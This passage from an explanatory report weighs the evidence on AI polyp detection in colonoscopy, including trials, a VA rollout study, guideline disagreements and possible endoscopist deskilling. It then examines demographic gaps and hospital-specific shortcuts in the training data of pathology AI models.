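The researchers suggest several ways endoscopists' behaviour could cancel out the software's help. Some may have dismissed a suspicious spot because the software drew no box around it, or ignored a box that was correct. Most worryingly, they may have inspected the bowel wall less thoroughly because they trusted the software to catch what they missed. CADe can mark only what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the endoscopist exposes it.

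The Stanford study was too small to contradict the trials. In a comparison with five units that had no CADe, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with CADe (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). That interval includes the pooled trial result, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4. The study is therefore compatible with a modest loss, no effect or the full benefit seen in trials.

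Some randomised trials found no gain either. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial of 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found an ADR of 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it. A US trial of another product, EndoVigilant, found no significant improvement in community practice, according to The Hospitalist's *AI-assisted colonoscopy doesn't always improve adenoma detection*. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) report results for four physicians in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans*, and three of the four had a lower ADR with the software. Combining their patients gives an ADR of 69% with CADe (85 of 124) and 80% without it (96 of 120).

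A larger comparison did find a small gain. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, about 70% of them with AI. The adenoma detection rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it, but detection of advanced adenomas did not improve.

Endoscopists who already find most adenomas might have little to gain from CADe. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this at four Taiwanese centres whose ADRs in the national screening programme had been between 51% and 71%. Among 1,356 patients, ADR was 58.5% with CADe and 53.3% without it. The difference of 5.2 points narrowly missed statistical significance (confidence interval −0.1 to 10.5).

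The trial's formal conclusion is that CADe was "noninferior", which is a weak claim because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an ADR up to 10 points lower. The superiority comparison is more informative, but the researchers had planned for 1,480 patients to detect a gain of 8.4 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. Most of the extra adenomas measured 5 mm or less, and the number of advanced adenomas per patient was almost the same in both groups (0.26 and 0.24).

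In Taiwan, less experienced endoscopists seemed to benefit more from CADe. Their ADR was 58.0% with CADe and 47.9% without it, which brought them level with their senior colleagues. Downes and colleagues found no such consistent pattern across trials, partly because researchers define experience differently.

### The VA study

In late 2022 the VA bought over 100 GI Genius units. It could not afford enough for every medical centre, so it gave them to randomly selected ones, according to registry text reproduced by MedPath. The random allocation allowed a much better test than a simple before-and-after comparison. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared the facilities that received the devices with those that did not. They gave each control facility a random "deployment date" so that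 it also had before and after periods.

| | Facilities with CADe | Control facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 42 | 97 |
| Endoscopists | 269 | 547 |
| Colonoscopies before | 71,594 | 151,792 |
| Colonoscopies after | 35,399 | 75,415 |
| ADR before | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| ADR after | 54.9% | 51.1% |
| Change | +4.2 points | −0.7 points |

Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at the CADe facilities and fell by 0.7 points at the control facilities. The CADe facilities would probably have seen a similar fall without the devices, so the estimated effect is 4.9 points, or about one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 20 colonoscopies.

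After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.22 (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28) for detecting an adenoma. The odds were therefore 22% higher, but the likelihood rose by only about a tenth, from an expected 50.0% to 54.9%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* incorrectly describes the 22% as an increase in likelihood.

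The gain is smaller than the 8 points in the pooled trials. One reason could be that the VA counted every colonoscopy at an equipped facility, whether or not the endoscopist turned the software on. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at these facilities, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. For a health system deciding whether to buy CADe, the effect of having the software available is more useful to know than the effect of using it, because buying it doesn't guarantee that endoscopists will use it.

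How the VA chose the facilities is not entirely clear. According to a summary of a talk by Dominitz, it gave priority to those with lower ADRs. However, the study's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah, excludes centres that acquired devices through non-random assignment, which may explain the discrepancy. The two groups also started only 1.1 points apart, and deliberately choosing weak performers would probably have produced a wider gap.

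Endoscopists at every level of earlier performance improved, even those with an ADR above 65%. This surprised Dominitz, who had expected the weakest to gain most. Of the endoscopists who started below 40%, 55% reached 40% at CADe facilities, compared with 20% at control facilities. Some low performers therefore improve without CADe, if only because an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more typical one.

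The benefit was also similar across patients' sex, race, ethnicity, and rural or urban residence, but was somewhat larger in older patients. Few trials of CADe have enough patients to compare these groups, so the VA result is important evidence that the software can help different groups about equally in routine care. It does not show that endoscopists miss the same share of adenomas in each group. If they missed more in one group before using the software, an equal gain would leave much of that gap in place.

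Most VA patients are men, so the study provides less evidence about women. The Italian and Taiwanese trials are somewhat reassuring because about half of their patients were women and ADR rose by similar amounts overall. VA results might also differ from those in places where insurance determines which clinic patients attend.

The researchers found no significant change in the detection of cancers or sessile serrated lesions, or in how often endoscopists removed harmless tissue. They had no data on polyp size, so they could not tell whether the software helped find advanced adenomas. They also did not know why each patient had a colonoscopy, and they did not follow patients to see who later developed cancer.

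The VA nevertheless decided, based on the results and the survey, to buy CADe for all its facilities. About 78% of the surveyed endoscopists liked using it, although half thought it gave too many false alarms. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% had noticed no effect on their own ADR. The VA performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so if the 4.9-point gain holds across the system, its doctors will find adenomas in nearly 12,000 more patients each year.

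### More adenomas, but fewer cancers?

In earlier research, each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with about 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy. If that relationship still holds, the VA's 4.9-point increase would prevent about 14% of these cancers.

There is good reason to doubt that calculation. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance from the body that advises England's health service, reports an objection from its clinical experts. The research on ADR and cancer predates AI, and endoscopists with high ADRs in those studies probably had better technique. They exposed more of the bowel wall, which would have helped them find dangerous lesions as well as small ones. CADe raises ADR without exposing more of the wall. One expert also told the committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer.

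On the other hand, advanced adenomas start out small, so removing small adenomas could still prevent some cancers years later. Dominitz also points to research in which CADe improved the detection of advanced polyps. Only long-term follow-up can show how much patients benefit from the extra detections.

A study presented in May 2026 seemed to show that AI improves colonoscopy outside trials. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes the analysis, which used TriNetX, a network of US electronic health records. Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues compared patients who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019, before AI was common, with patients from 2022–2025, matching more than 1.5 million people in each period on characteristics such as age and other illnesses. Cancer appeared 6 to 36 months after the colonoscopy in 0.21% of the earlier group and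 0.11% of the later one, a 47% reduction.

The study cannot show that AI caused that reduction, because it compared two periods rather than colonoscopies with and without AI. Many patients in the "AI era" presumably had a colonoscopy without AI. Over the same years, hospitals ran programmes to improve quality, endoscopists paid more attention to their ADRs, and guidelines on follow-up changed. Butt himself calls the result a "temporal association, and not causation".

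The database records adenomas in only 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, whereas a typical endoscopist finds them in a quarter to a half of patients. It evidently misses most adenomas, so the apparent doubling could reflect better record-keeping. Also, someone who had a colonoscopy in late 2025 could not have completed 36 months of follow-up by May 2026. Unless the researchers corrected for this, they would have counted too few cancers in the later group.

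The reduction is also too large for CADe alone to explain. Even if every colonoscopy in the later period had used CADe, ADR had risen by the 8 percentage points seen in trials, and the earlier link between ADR and cancer had held, the expected reduction would have been about 22%.

Better evidence should come from trials that follow patients for years. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* names one large study, ACCEPT, that could show whether CADe reduces cancer and deaths.

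### Why the guideline panels disagreed

Three panels considered largely the same evidence on computer-aided detection (CADe) in 2024 and 2025 and reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation. A panel convened by *The BMJ* recommended against CADe, as The Hospitalist (2025) reported. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) recommended it by 13 votes to 6.

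No trial had measured cancers or deaths, so the panels relied on a simulation. It followed 100,000 imaginary people in their sixties for ten years after a colonoscopy with or without CADe. Bretthauer and colleagues give the results per 10,000 people:

| Over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
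| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On these figures, about 58 more people need follow-up colonoscopy for each cancer prevented. The burden is much more certain than the benefit, because the intervals for both cancers and deaths include possible harm. The simulation took its link between ADR and cancer from observational research, so the objection from NICE's experts applies here too.

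The Taiwanese trial provides some direct evidence of the burden. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the CADe group needed another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the other group. The share who needed one at three years did not differ significantly between the groups.

The evidence was so uncertain that the recommendation depended on what the panels thought patients would value. ESGE's panel judged that most well-informed patients would accept extra follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The six members who disagreed voted for a statement that put more weight on avoiding unnecessary colonoscopies, anxiety and the removal of polyps that would never have caused harm. Both sides were guessing, because the researchers supporting the panels had searched for relevant studies of patients' views on CADe and found none.

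ESGE also limited its advice to people who come for screening or for surveillance after earlier polyps, while the shared evidence review also considered people with symptoms. ESGE did not allow members with a financial interest in CADe to vote.

The AGA made no recommendation for or against the software. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, it accepts that the software helps find polyps but rates the certainty of evidence on cancer and deaths as very low. The panel's other reason, quoted in Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; 'close tradeoff' of cost/benefit* (2025), was that the desirable and undesirable effects were nearly balanced. Given that view, the panel could reasonably leave the choice to doctors and patients.

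The AGA planned to revisit its guideline within one to two years but does not appear to have done so yet. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has drafted its own guidance, which was open for public comment until 5 July 2026 (ASGE, 2026).

In March 2026, NICE said that hospitals in England's National Health Service may use six CADe products for four years, provided the companies collect evidence on the size and type of adenomas found, later cancers and changes in patients' care. NICE will then decide whether to recommend routine use. Using an economic model, it estimated that each product had about a 50% chance of being good value.

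That permission does not cover people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Most trials excluded them, although their bowels can look different and they may have different kinds of polyps. As a result, evidence that CADe works is weakest for some of the patients at highest risk. In one retrospective study of GI Genius in inflammatory bowel disease, ADR was 38% lower in relative terms with the software, but Downes and colleagues caution that the study's design may explain this result.

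### Do endoscopists lose skill?

An endoscopist who gets used to CADe's boxes might search less carefully when they are absent. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported the first clinical evidence of this, from four Polish centres that had introduced CADe in late 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. They compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the introduction with those done without CADe in the three months after.

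The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, is not convinced that CADe caused the drop. The paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI, so they may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. It also does not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. ADR was low from the start, so the result is hard to generalise to endoscopists who meet the US minimum of 35%.

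One difference between the groups, however, should have raised ADR slightly. Women made up 62% of the patients before CADe and 55% after, and men are more likely to have adenomas. But the study had no comparison centres without CADe, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have affected results over such short periods.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports an ADR of 25.3% for colonoscopies with the software on, lower than the 28.4% endoscopists achieved before they had CADe. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else, such as a change in patients, lowered ADR both with and without the software. The second explanation seems at least as plausible after only three months.

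Two later studies did not find a loss of skill, though neither repeated the Polish design exactly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

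| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group improved with the software, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before having it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval. However, the Norwegian researchers did not count polyps under 5 mm, and a loss of skill might affect those first. They also tested endoscopists after removing CADe, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still switching between examinations with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once the software is gone.

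The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covers three years and 4,712 matched patients at a single Japanese centre. It comes closer to the Polish situation because endoscopists worked with and without CADe during the same period. Detection without the software did not decline, and endoscopists who started with a high ADR maintained it. However, ordinary gains in experience over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

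If CADe erodes skill, trials may have exaggerated its benefits. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, notes that endoscopists in many trials alternated between examinations with and without the software. Their unassisted results might have been worse than normal, making CADe look better. This effect cannot explain the VA's result if its control facilities had no CADe devices during the study, because endoscopists there could not have become dependent on them.

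NICE's committee considered the evidence on lost skill too weak for a firm conclusion. A separate worry is that trainees could come to rely on the boxes before they learn to find polyps unaided. An editorial published with the VA study, which Calafiore summarises, warns that CADe could hide this weakness until the trainee has to work without the software.

### Optical diagnosis and upper endoscopy

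Some CADe products also offer optical diagnosis. If they could reliably identify harmless polyps, they would reduce the burden of the additional small polyps that CADe detects. An endoscopist could leave a harmless polyp in place, or remove and discard it without paying for a pathologist to examine it.

El-Mosalamy and colleagues rated optical diagnosis among the most mature uses of AI in colorectal cancer, but NICE restricts it to research. Downes and colleagues show that the evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests. They included only studies in which endoscopists used the software during live colonoscopies and combined its output with their own judgement. Nine studies qualified, covering three products, and each assessed between 61 and 630 polyps. Some found that the software improved sensitivity, others found that it reduced sensitivity or made no clear difference,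 and some did not compare it with endoscopists working alone.

The way researchers counted results may also have made the software look better than it is. Several studies excluded polyps on which the endoscopist had low confidence, where help would be most useful. Others classed sessile serrated lesions as harmless, but an endoscopist who did the same in practice could leave in place a lesion that later became cancer.

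None of these results applies to upper endoscopy. Software for the oesophagus and stomach must detect different lesions against a different background, so it needs its own trials.

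## Who is in the training data, and what else does a model learn from it?

The VA study was large enough to compare patients by race and sex. The image collections that developers use for training are usually smaller, and many include little information about the patients. A model may do worse on patient groups that are rare in its training data. It may also learn to recognize things other than disease, such as which hospital prepared a slide.

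### Whose tissue is on the slides?

TCGA, the public collection behind much pathology research, is a convenience sample. Hospitals sent tumours that met strict criteria, not a cross-section of their patients. Wang, Steensma and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of The Cancer Genome Atlas cases*, compared it with US cancer registries. Across 18 cancers, 82% of TCGA patients were White, slightly below the registries' 85%. Black patients made up 8.5%, against 11.3% in the registries, but the difference varied greatly between cancers:

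| Cancer | Black patients in TCGA | Share in TCGA | Share of US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 59 of 285 | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Breast | 183 of 1,002 | 18.3% | 11.8% |
| Liver | 17 of 367 | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Prostate | 7 of 156 | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Pancreas | 7 of 180 | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Stomach | 13 of 381 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The prostate row is misleading because Wang and colleagues had race data for only 156 of the 500 prostate patients. *Integrative comparison of the genomic and transcriptomic landscape between prostate cancer patients* had race data for nearly all of 498 patients and reported a Black share of 11.4%. That is still below the US figure, but most of the apparent gap came from missing records.

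TCGA represents the world's population much less well than it represents that of the United States. *Ancestry-specific predisposing germline variants in cancer* classified 9,899 TCGA patients by genetic ancestry. About 83% had European ancestry, 10% African and 7% East Asian. Only 48 patients had South Asian ancestry and 41 had Native or Latin American ancestry, spread over 33 types of cancer.

Researchers usually build and test models one cancer at a time, so the numbers within each cancer matter more than the overall shares. According to *MicroRNAs and Cancer Racial Disparities*, only five cancers in TCGA have more than 50 non-Hispanic Black patients, four have more than 50 Asian patients, and none has more than 50 Hispanic patients. Some patients also can't be included in comparisons by race because nobody recorded their race. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*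 (2025) reports that race was missing for 165 of 941 TCGA lung cancer patients, and Wang and colleagues left out Hispanic ethnicity because 24% of records lacked it.

TCGA's slides also come from relatively few places. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, traced 8,579 slides to 141 hospitals and tissue suppliers, 24 of which provided over 74% of the slides. Most of the 24 are American, and a few are hospitals in countries such as Canada, Poland and Brazil. Of the 141 sites, 57 supplied slides of only one type of cancer, so a model that recognised one of those sites could identify the cancer type without using the tumour's appearance.

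### What the foundation models trained on

Most of the largest foundation models trained on private slides instead. Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMidnight*, and the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* list the sources:

| Model | Slides | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, and institutions in other countries |
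| Virchow | 1.5 million | Memorial Sloan Kettering |
| H-Optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | Private |
| UNI2-H | 350,000 | Private |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 | Private |
| UNI | 100,426 | Private |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | About 12,000 | TCGA |

Neither comparison gives the patients' race. The slide counts also overstate how varied the collections are, since one patient can supply many slides. *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Virchow's 1.5 million slides came from about 100,000 patients, or about 15 slides each.

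Developers who want a higher benchmark score have little reason to collect more slides. OpenMidnight 1.1 ranked fourth of 14 models on one set of benchmarks, close behind Virchow2, which was trained on about 250 times as many slides. When Grandhi and colleagues trained an earlier version of OpenMidnight on a random quarter of its slides, its average score on another benchmark fell only from 0.815 to 0.807. But these scores are averages over whole test sets, so a model could lose accuracy on a small group of patients with little change in its score.

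Public alternatives to TCGA also have gaps. *DaX* (2026) describes a model trained on 104,569 slides from TCGA, GTEx (a collection of post-mortem tissue) and HISTAI (a newer public collection). Its developers expect the mixture to reduce bias towards any one source, but nobody can fully check this because HISTAI does not disclose where its slides came from. Hewitt, Reitsam and colleagues (2026), in *HISTAI*, found age and sex for only 55% of the collection's cases, and nearly half of the cases were skin specimens. In 60 of the 198 cases they reviewed, the designated field did not contain a clear, correct diagnosis.

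Smaller collections are starting to fill some of the geographic gaps. *The PAR dataset* contains prostate biopsies from 185 consecutive patients in Erbil, Iraq, with each slide scanned on three machines. It is too small to train a foundation model, but developers can use it to test whether existing models work on these patients.

### Endoscopy collections

Public endoscopy collections tend to contain many images of few patients. CVC-ClinicDB, a standard test set for polyp software, has 612 images from 29 videos. A Korean team obtained over 3.3 million frames from 117 colonoscopies at one hospital (*Real-World Colonoscopy Video Integration to Improve Artificial Intelligence Polyp Detection Performance*). Neighbouring frames show the same polyp, so millions of frames add little variety.

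The datasets also come from a narrow range of places. The images in Kvasir, a widely used collection, came from a single Norwegian health trust, according to *Deep learning driven colorectal polyp analysis*. *REAL-Colon* (Biffi, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer collection from a team that includes doctors at hospitals in Italy, Austria and Japan.

No one appears to have published a count of how often endoscopy collections omit patients' race, sex or country. Descriptions written for developers tend to focus on the images. The Korean paper, for example, describes the annotations and the number of images or videos in CVC-ClinicDB and three other public sets, but does not say who the patients were. A developer could not use a collection that omits race to compare polyp detection in Black and White patients.

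Narrow training data are a reason to test for a performance gap, but they don't prove that one exists. The VA's finding of similar gains across racial groups is better evidence about whether GI Genius is fair than a list of its training hospitals would be.

### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. The pen marks described earlier could have become one. Each hospital's staining, processing and scanning leave visual traces on its slides, called a site signature, which can become a shortcut too.

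Suppose two hospitals each contribute slides from 100 patients with the same cancer. At Hospital A, 80 patients have a certain mutation, and at Hospital B, 20 do. Hospital A also stains its slides a little darker. A model trained to predict the mutation from these slides can reduce its errors by scoring dark slides high and pale slides low, even if it detects no effect of the mutation on the tissue.

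The researchers then test the model on randomly held-out patients from the same two hospitals, so darkness still predicts the mutation. If a random patient with the mutation is paired with a random patient without it, the first comes from A and the second from B in 64% of pairs, and the model ranks those pairs correctly. In another 32% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and the model ranks them no better than chance. Its AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although it has learned nothing about the mutation. At a third hospital, where every slide has the same stain, its AUROC would be 0.5.

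Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that this happens in TCGA. They first trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide, using slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUROC for each cancer was between 0.96 and 1.00. A network given only clinical information about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.62, so most of the identifying information was in the images.

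Howard and colleagues found that models could still identify the hospital a slide came from after stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides to a common standard. They tried several methods, including converting the slides to greyscale, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalisation changes colour but leaves much of the fine texture, which also differed between hospitals.

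Foundation models still pick up which hospital a slide came from. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from features produced by UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow. On kidney slides from eight TCGA hospitals, it was right 74% to 79% of the time. All three models had trained on private slides, so they had not simply memorised TCGA's hospitals.

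### Keeping each hospital on one side

Howard and colleagues' remedy, preserved-site cross-validation, keeps all of a hospital's patients together in either training or testing. The researchers divide the hospitals into three sets, train a model on two and test it on the third, then repeat this until each set has served as the test set. They use an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that the proportion of patients with the feature of interest is as similar as possible across the sets.

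They compared this method with ordinary cross-validation, which ignores hospitals when it divides the patients. Of 56 features that models could predict with hospitals mixed, 51 had a lower AUROC with hospitals separated, and 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the largest falls were for ancestry:

| Feature | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.80 | 0.51 |
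| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| *ALK* fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Results barely changed for features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade and the main subtypes of breast cancer, or for some molecular features, including *BRAF* mutations and microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer. Mixing hospitals therefore doesn't invalidate every result from TCGA, but it makes results hard to trust where the feature varies between hospitals and has no known effect on tissue.

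A more direct test used slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients mostly had African ancestry. Models trained on other Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from its European-ancestry patients more often than models trained without any Chicago slides. This would be expected if the models had learned to recognize the hospital rather than ancestry. However, the test included only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry.

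Separating hospitals makes the score more realistic, but it doesn't stop a model from learning site signatures. It can also be hard to do well when few hospitals contribute data. In the colorectal data, one hospital supplied most of the patients with a known microsatellite result, so over three-quarters of those patients ended up in one set. The method will also miss a real link between tissue and mutation if that link exists at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues still regard testing on an entirely separate dataset as the gold standard.

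### Sex, age and race in 1.3 million slides

Most of the ancestry signal in TCGA breast slides apparently came from the hospitals. One way to look for a signal in the tissue itself is to study slides from a single laboratory system. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) did this on a very large scale at Mount Sinai, a New York health system that stains and scans its routine slides centrally.

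The dataset included 1,302,440 H&E slides from 257,322 patients, covering 25 organs. The patients were much more varied than TCGA's. Among those with a recorded race, 44% were White, 23% Hispanic or Latino, 17.5% Black and 9% Asian, but race was missing for 19% of all patients.

After software removed pen marks and other artefacts, a foundation model turned each tile into 384 numbers. The researchers then trained a separate multiple-instance model for each organ to predict sex, age group or self-reported race, and tested it on a random fifth of the data. They repeated this ten times. They did not predict sex for organs such as the prostate and breast, which left 69 combinations of organ and demographic attribute.

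Averaged across organs, the models predicted sex best, with an AUROC of 0.828, followed by age group at 0.733 and self-reported race at 0.662. The race figure averages five comparisons, each between one category and all the others. Across organs, the models were best at identifying Black patients (0.75) and White patients (0.72), and only slightly better than chance for the category "Other" (0.54).

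The results behind these averages varied widely between organs. The AUROC for predicting sex was 0.970 in stomach tissue and 0.965 in the colon and rectum, but only 0.594 in the pancreas. Race was most predictable in skin (0.793), followed by the stomach (0.776) and the colon and rectum (0.759). The pancreas had by far the fewest patients, which may partly explain its low figures. But the amount of data can't explain all the variation, since the thyroid had only about 3,200 patients and an AUROC of 0.931 for sex.

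A model could achieve such results without detecting any difference in normal tissue. If one group has more of a certain disease, for example, recognising the disease helps to predict the group. Chen and colleagues therefore added several controls:

- They balanced the training data, so that the model saw each demographic category equally often.
- They sorted cases into clusters with similar diagnoses, using the text of the pathology reports, and measured how well the original model ranked patients within each cluster.
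- They retrained the model on small groups of cases, with one case from each demographic category and similar diagnoses within the group. For comparison, they also trained on groups that ignored diagnosis.

| AUROC | Original | Balanced categories | Within similar diagnoses | Grouped training, any diagnosis | Grouped training, similar diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, stomach | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
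| Sex, colon and rectum | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.727 | 0.728 |
| Race, stomach | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| Race, colon and rectum | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.645 |
| Race, skin | 0.793 | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.728 |

Across all organs, balancing the categories reduced the mean AUROC for race by only 0.018, and comparing patients within similar diagnoses reduced it by only 0.012.

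The large falls in the last two columns are easy to misread because the researchers also changed how they trained the model. For sex in the colon and rectum, the AUROC dropped from 0.965 to 0.728 when they grouped cases by diagnosis, but it dropped just as far when the groups ignored diagnosis, so the new training method must have caused nearly all of the fall. Under the paper's rules, grouped training used about 2,000 colorectal cases in each round, compared with about 24,000 in the original training, so the model had much less to learn from.

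Something associated with sex, age and race therefore remained after every control, but the study can't show what it was. The clusters were broad and could not capture why a patient had a biopsy, exactly where the doctor took it, or what treatment the patient had already received. The researchers also split patients between training and test data at random rather than by clinic or year. Central staining removes one difference between clinics, but any trace left earlier, such as by how a clinic handled fresh tissue, would appear in both sets.

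Chen and colleagues offer possible explanations, which they found with an AI-assisted literature search and have not tested. Pigment in the outer layer of skin could help predict race, but so could differences in which skin conditions doctors choose to biopsy. Men and women may differ in the types of stomach cancer they get or in how the stomach lining responds to infection.

### Does a model that can predict race use it?

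The Mount Sinai researchers trained their models to predict race, whereas developers train diagnostic models to predict disease. Both kinds of model can start from the same features but rely on different ones, so the Mount Sinai result doesn't show that diagnostic models use race.

A simplified foundation model might describe a tile with two numbers, *h* = (nucleus size, pigment). A model that predicts race from *h* might learn the weights *v* = (0, 1) and use only pigment, while one that predicts cancer might learn *w* = (1, 0) and use only nucleus size. If two groups of patients differ by *d* = (0, 2), their race scores differ by *v·d* = 2, but their cancer scores differ by *w·d* = 0. Researchers at Mount Sinai showed that a useful *v* exists for many organs. Finding out whether a diagnostic model uses the same information requires examining its *w*.

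According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work found information about race inside models trained to identify subtypes of breast and lung cancer. That comes closer to showing that the models use race, but a model can retain information without basing its answer on it. Dehkharghanian and colleagues' study of whether models learn to identify hospitals has the same weakness. They compared KimiaNet, a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA, with a network of the same design trained on everyday photographs. Features from KimiaNet identified the hospital with 86% accuracy, against 70% for the other network. They concluded that KimiaNet had used site signatures to classify cancers, but it may instead have learned to describe tissue in more detail.

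Different scores for different groups don't prove that a model uses group membership. If one group tends to have more aggressive tumours, a model that responds only to the tumour will still give that group higher scores on average. Even a higher error rate in one group could come from poorer slides or too few training examples from that group.

To test convincingly whether a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the diagnosis changes. Lin and colleagues did this for the hospital a slide came from. They trained models to tell two soft-tissue cancers apart, using slides from hospitals that each supplied only one of the two. They then tested the models on slides of the other cancer from each hospital. With UNI's features, accuracy fell from 94% to 22%. A model that couldn't tell the cancers apart would score about 50% by guessing, so this one must have been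 relying on the hospital. The training data were deliberately extreme, so the result shows only that models will use the hospital when it predicts the answer perfectly.

Researchers could adapt this test to race by training a diagnostic model on data in which race and diagnosis are linked, then testing it on data in which the link is reversed. That would show whether a model can learn the shortcut. To find out whether an existing product uses it, they could edit the images. For example, they could lighten or darken the pigment in healthy skin without altering the tumour, and check whether the diagnosis changes. They could also remove the features that predict race and compare the effect with removing an equal number of features at random. If only removing the race-predicting features changed the diagnoses, the model was probably using them, though they might also carry information about the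 disease.

Any of these tests should compare slides from the same hospital and scanner. Otherwise, a model that relies on the hospital could appear to rely on race, and the two problems need different remedies. The three European-ancestry patients in Chicago, for example, were at risk of error because of where they were treated.

Chen and colleagues did not run such tests on a diagnostic model, and they present their results as a guide to where others should look. A model's use of patient characteristics would not always be harmful. Many cancers become more common with age, so a model that infers a patient's age from the tissue might estimate risk more accurately. But a link learned in one population may not hold in another, and the model will then make more mistakes for some patients there.

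## Do pathology models make more mistakes for some groups?

Two large audits, from 2024 and 2025, found that research models made more mistakes for some groups. In both, models were less accurate at telling lung cancer subtypes apart in Black patients. Most other gaps are less certain, because the audits included few patients from the smaller groups. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of a slide-reading product that hospitals can buy.

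### Breast, lung and brain tumours

Anurag Vaidya and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, carried out the first broad audit. They built models to tell ductal from lobular breast cancer, to tell adenocarcinoma from squamous cell cancer of the lung, and to predict whether a glioma (a type of brain tumour) has a mutation in the *IDH1* gene, which affects how the tumour responds to treatment.

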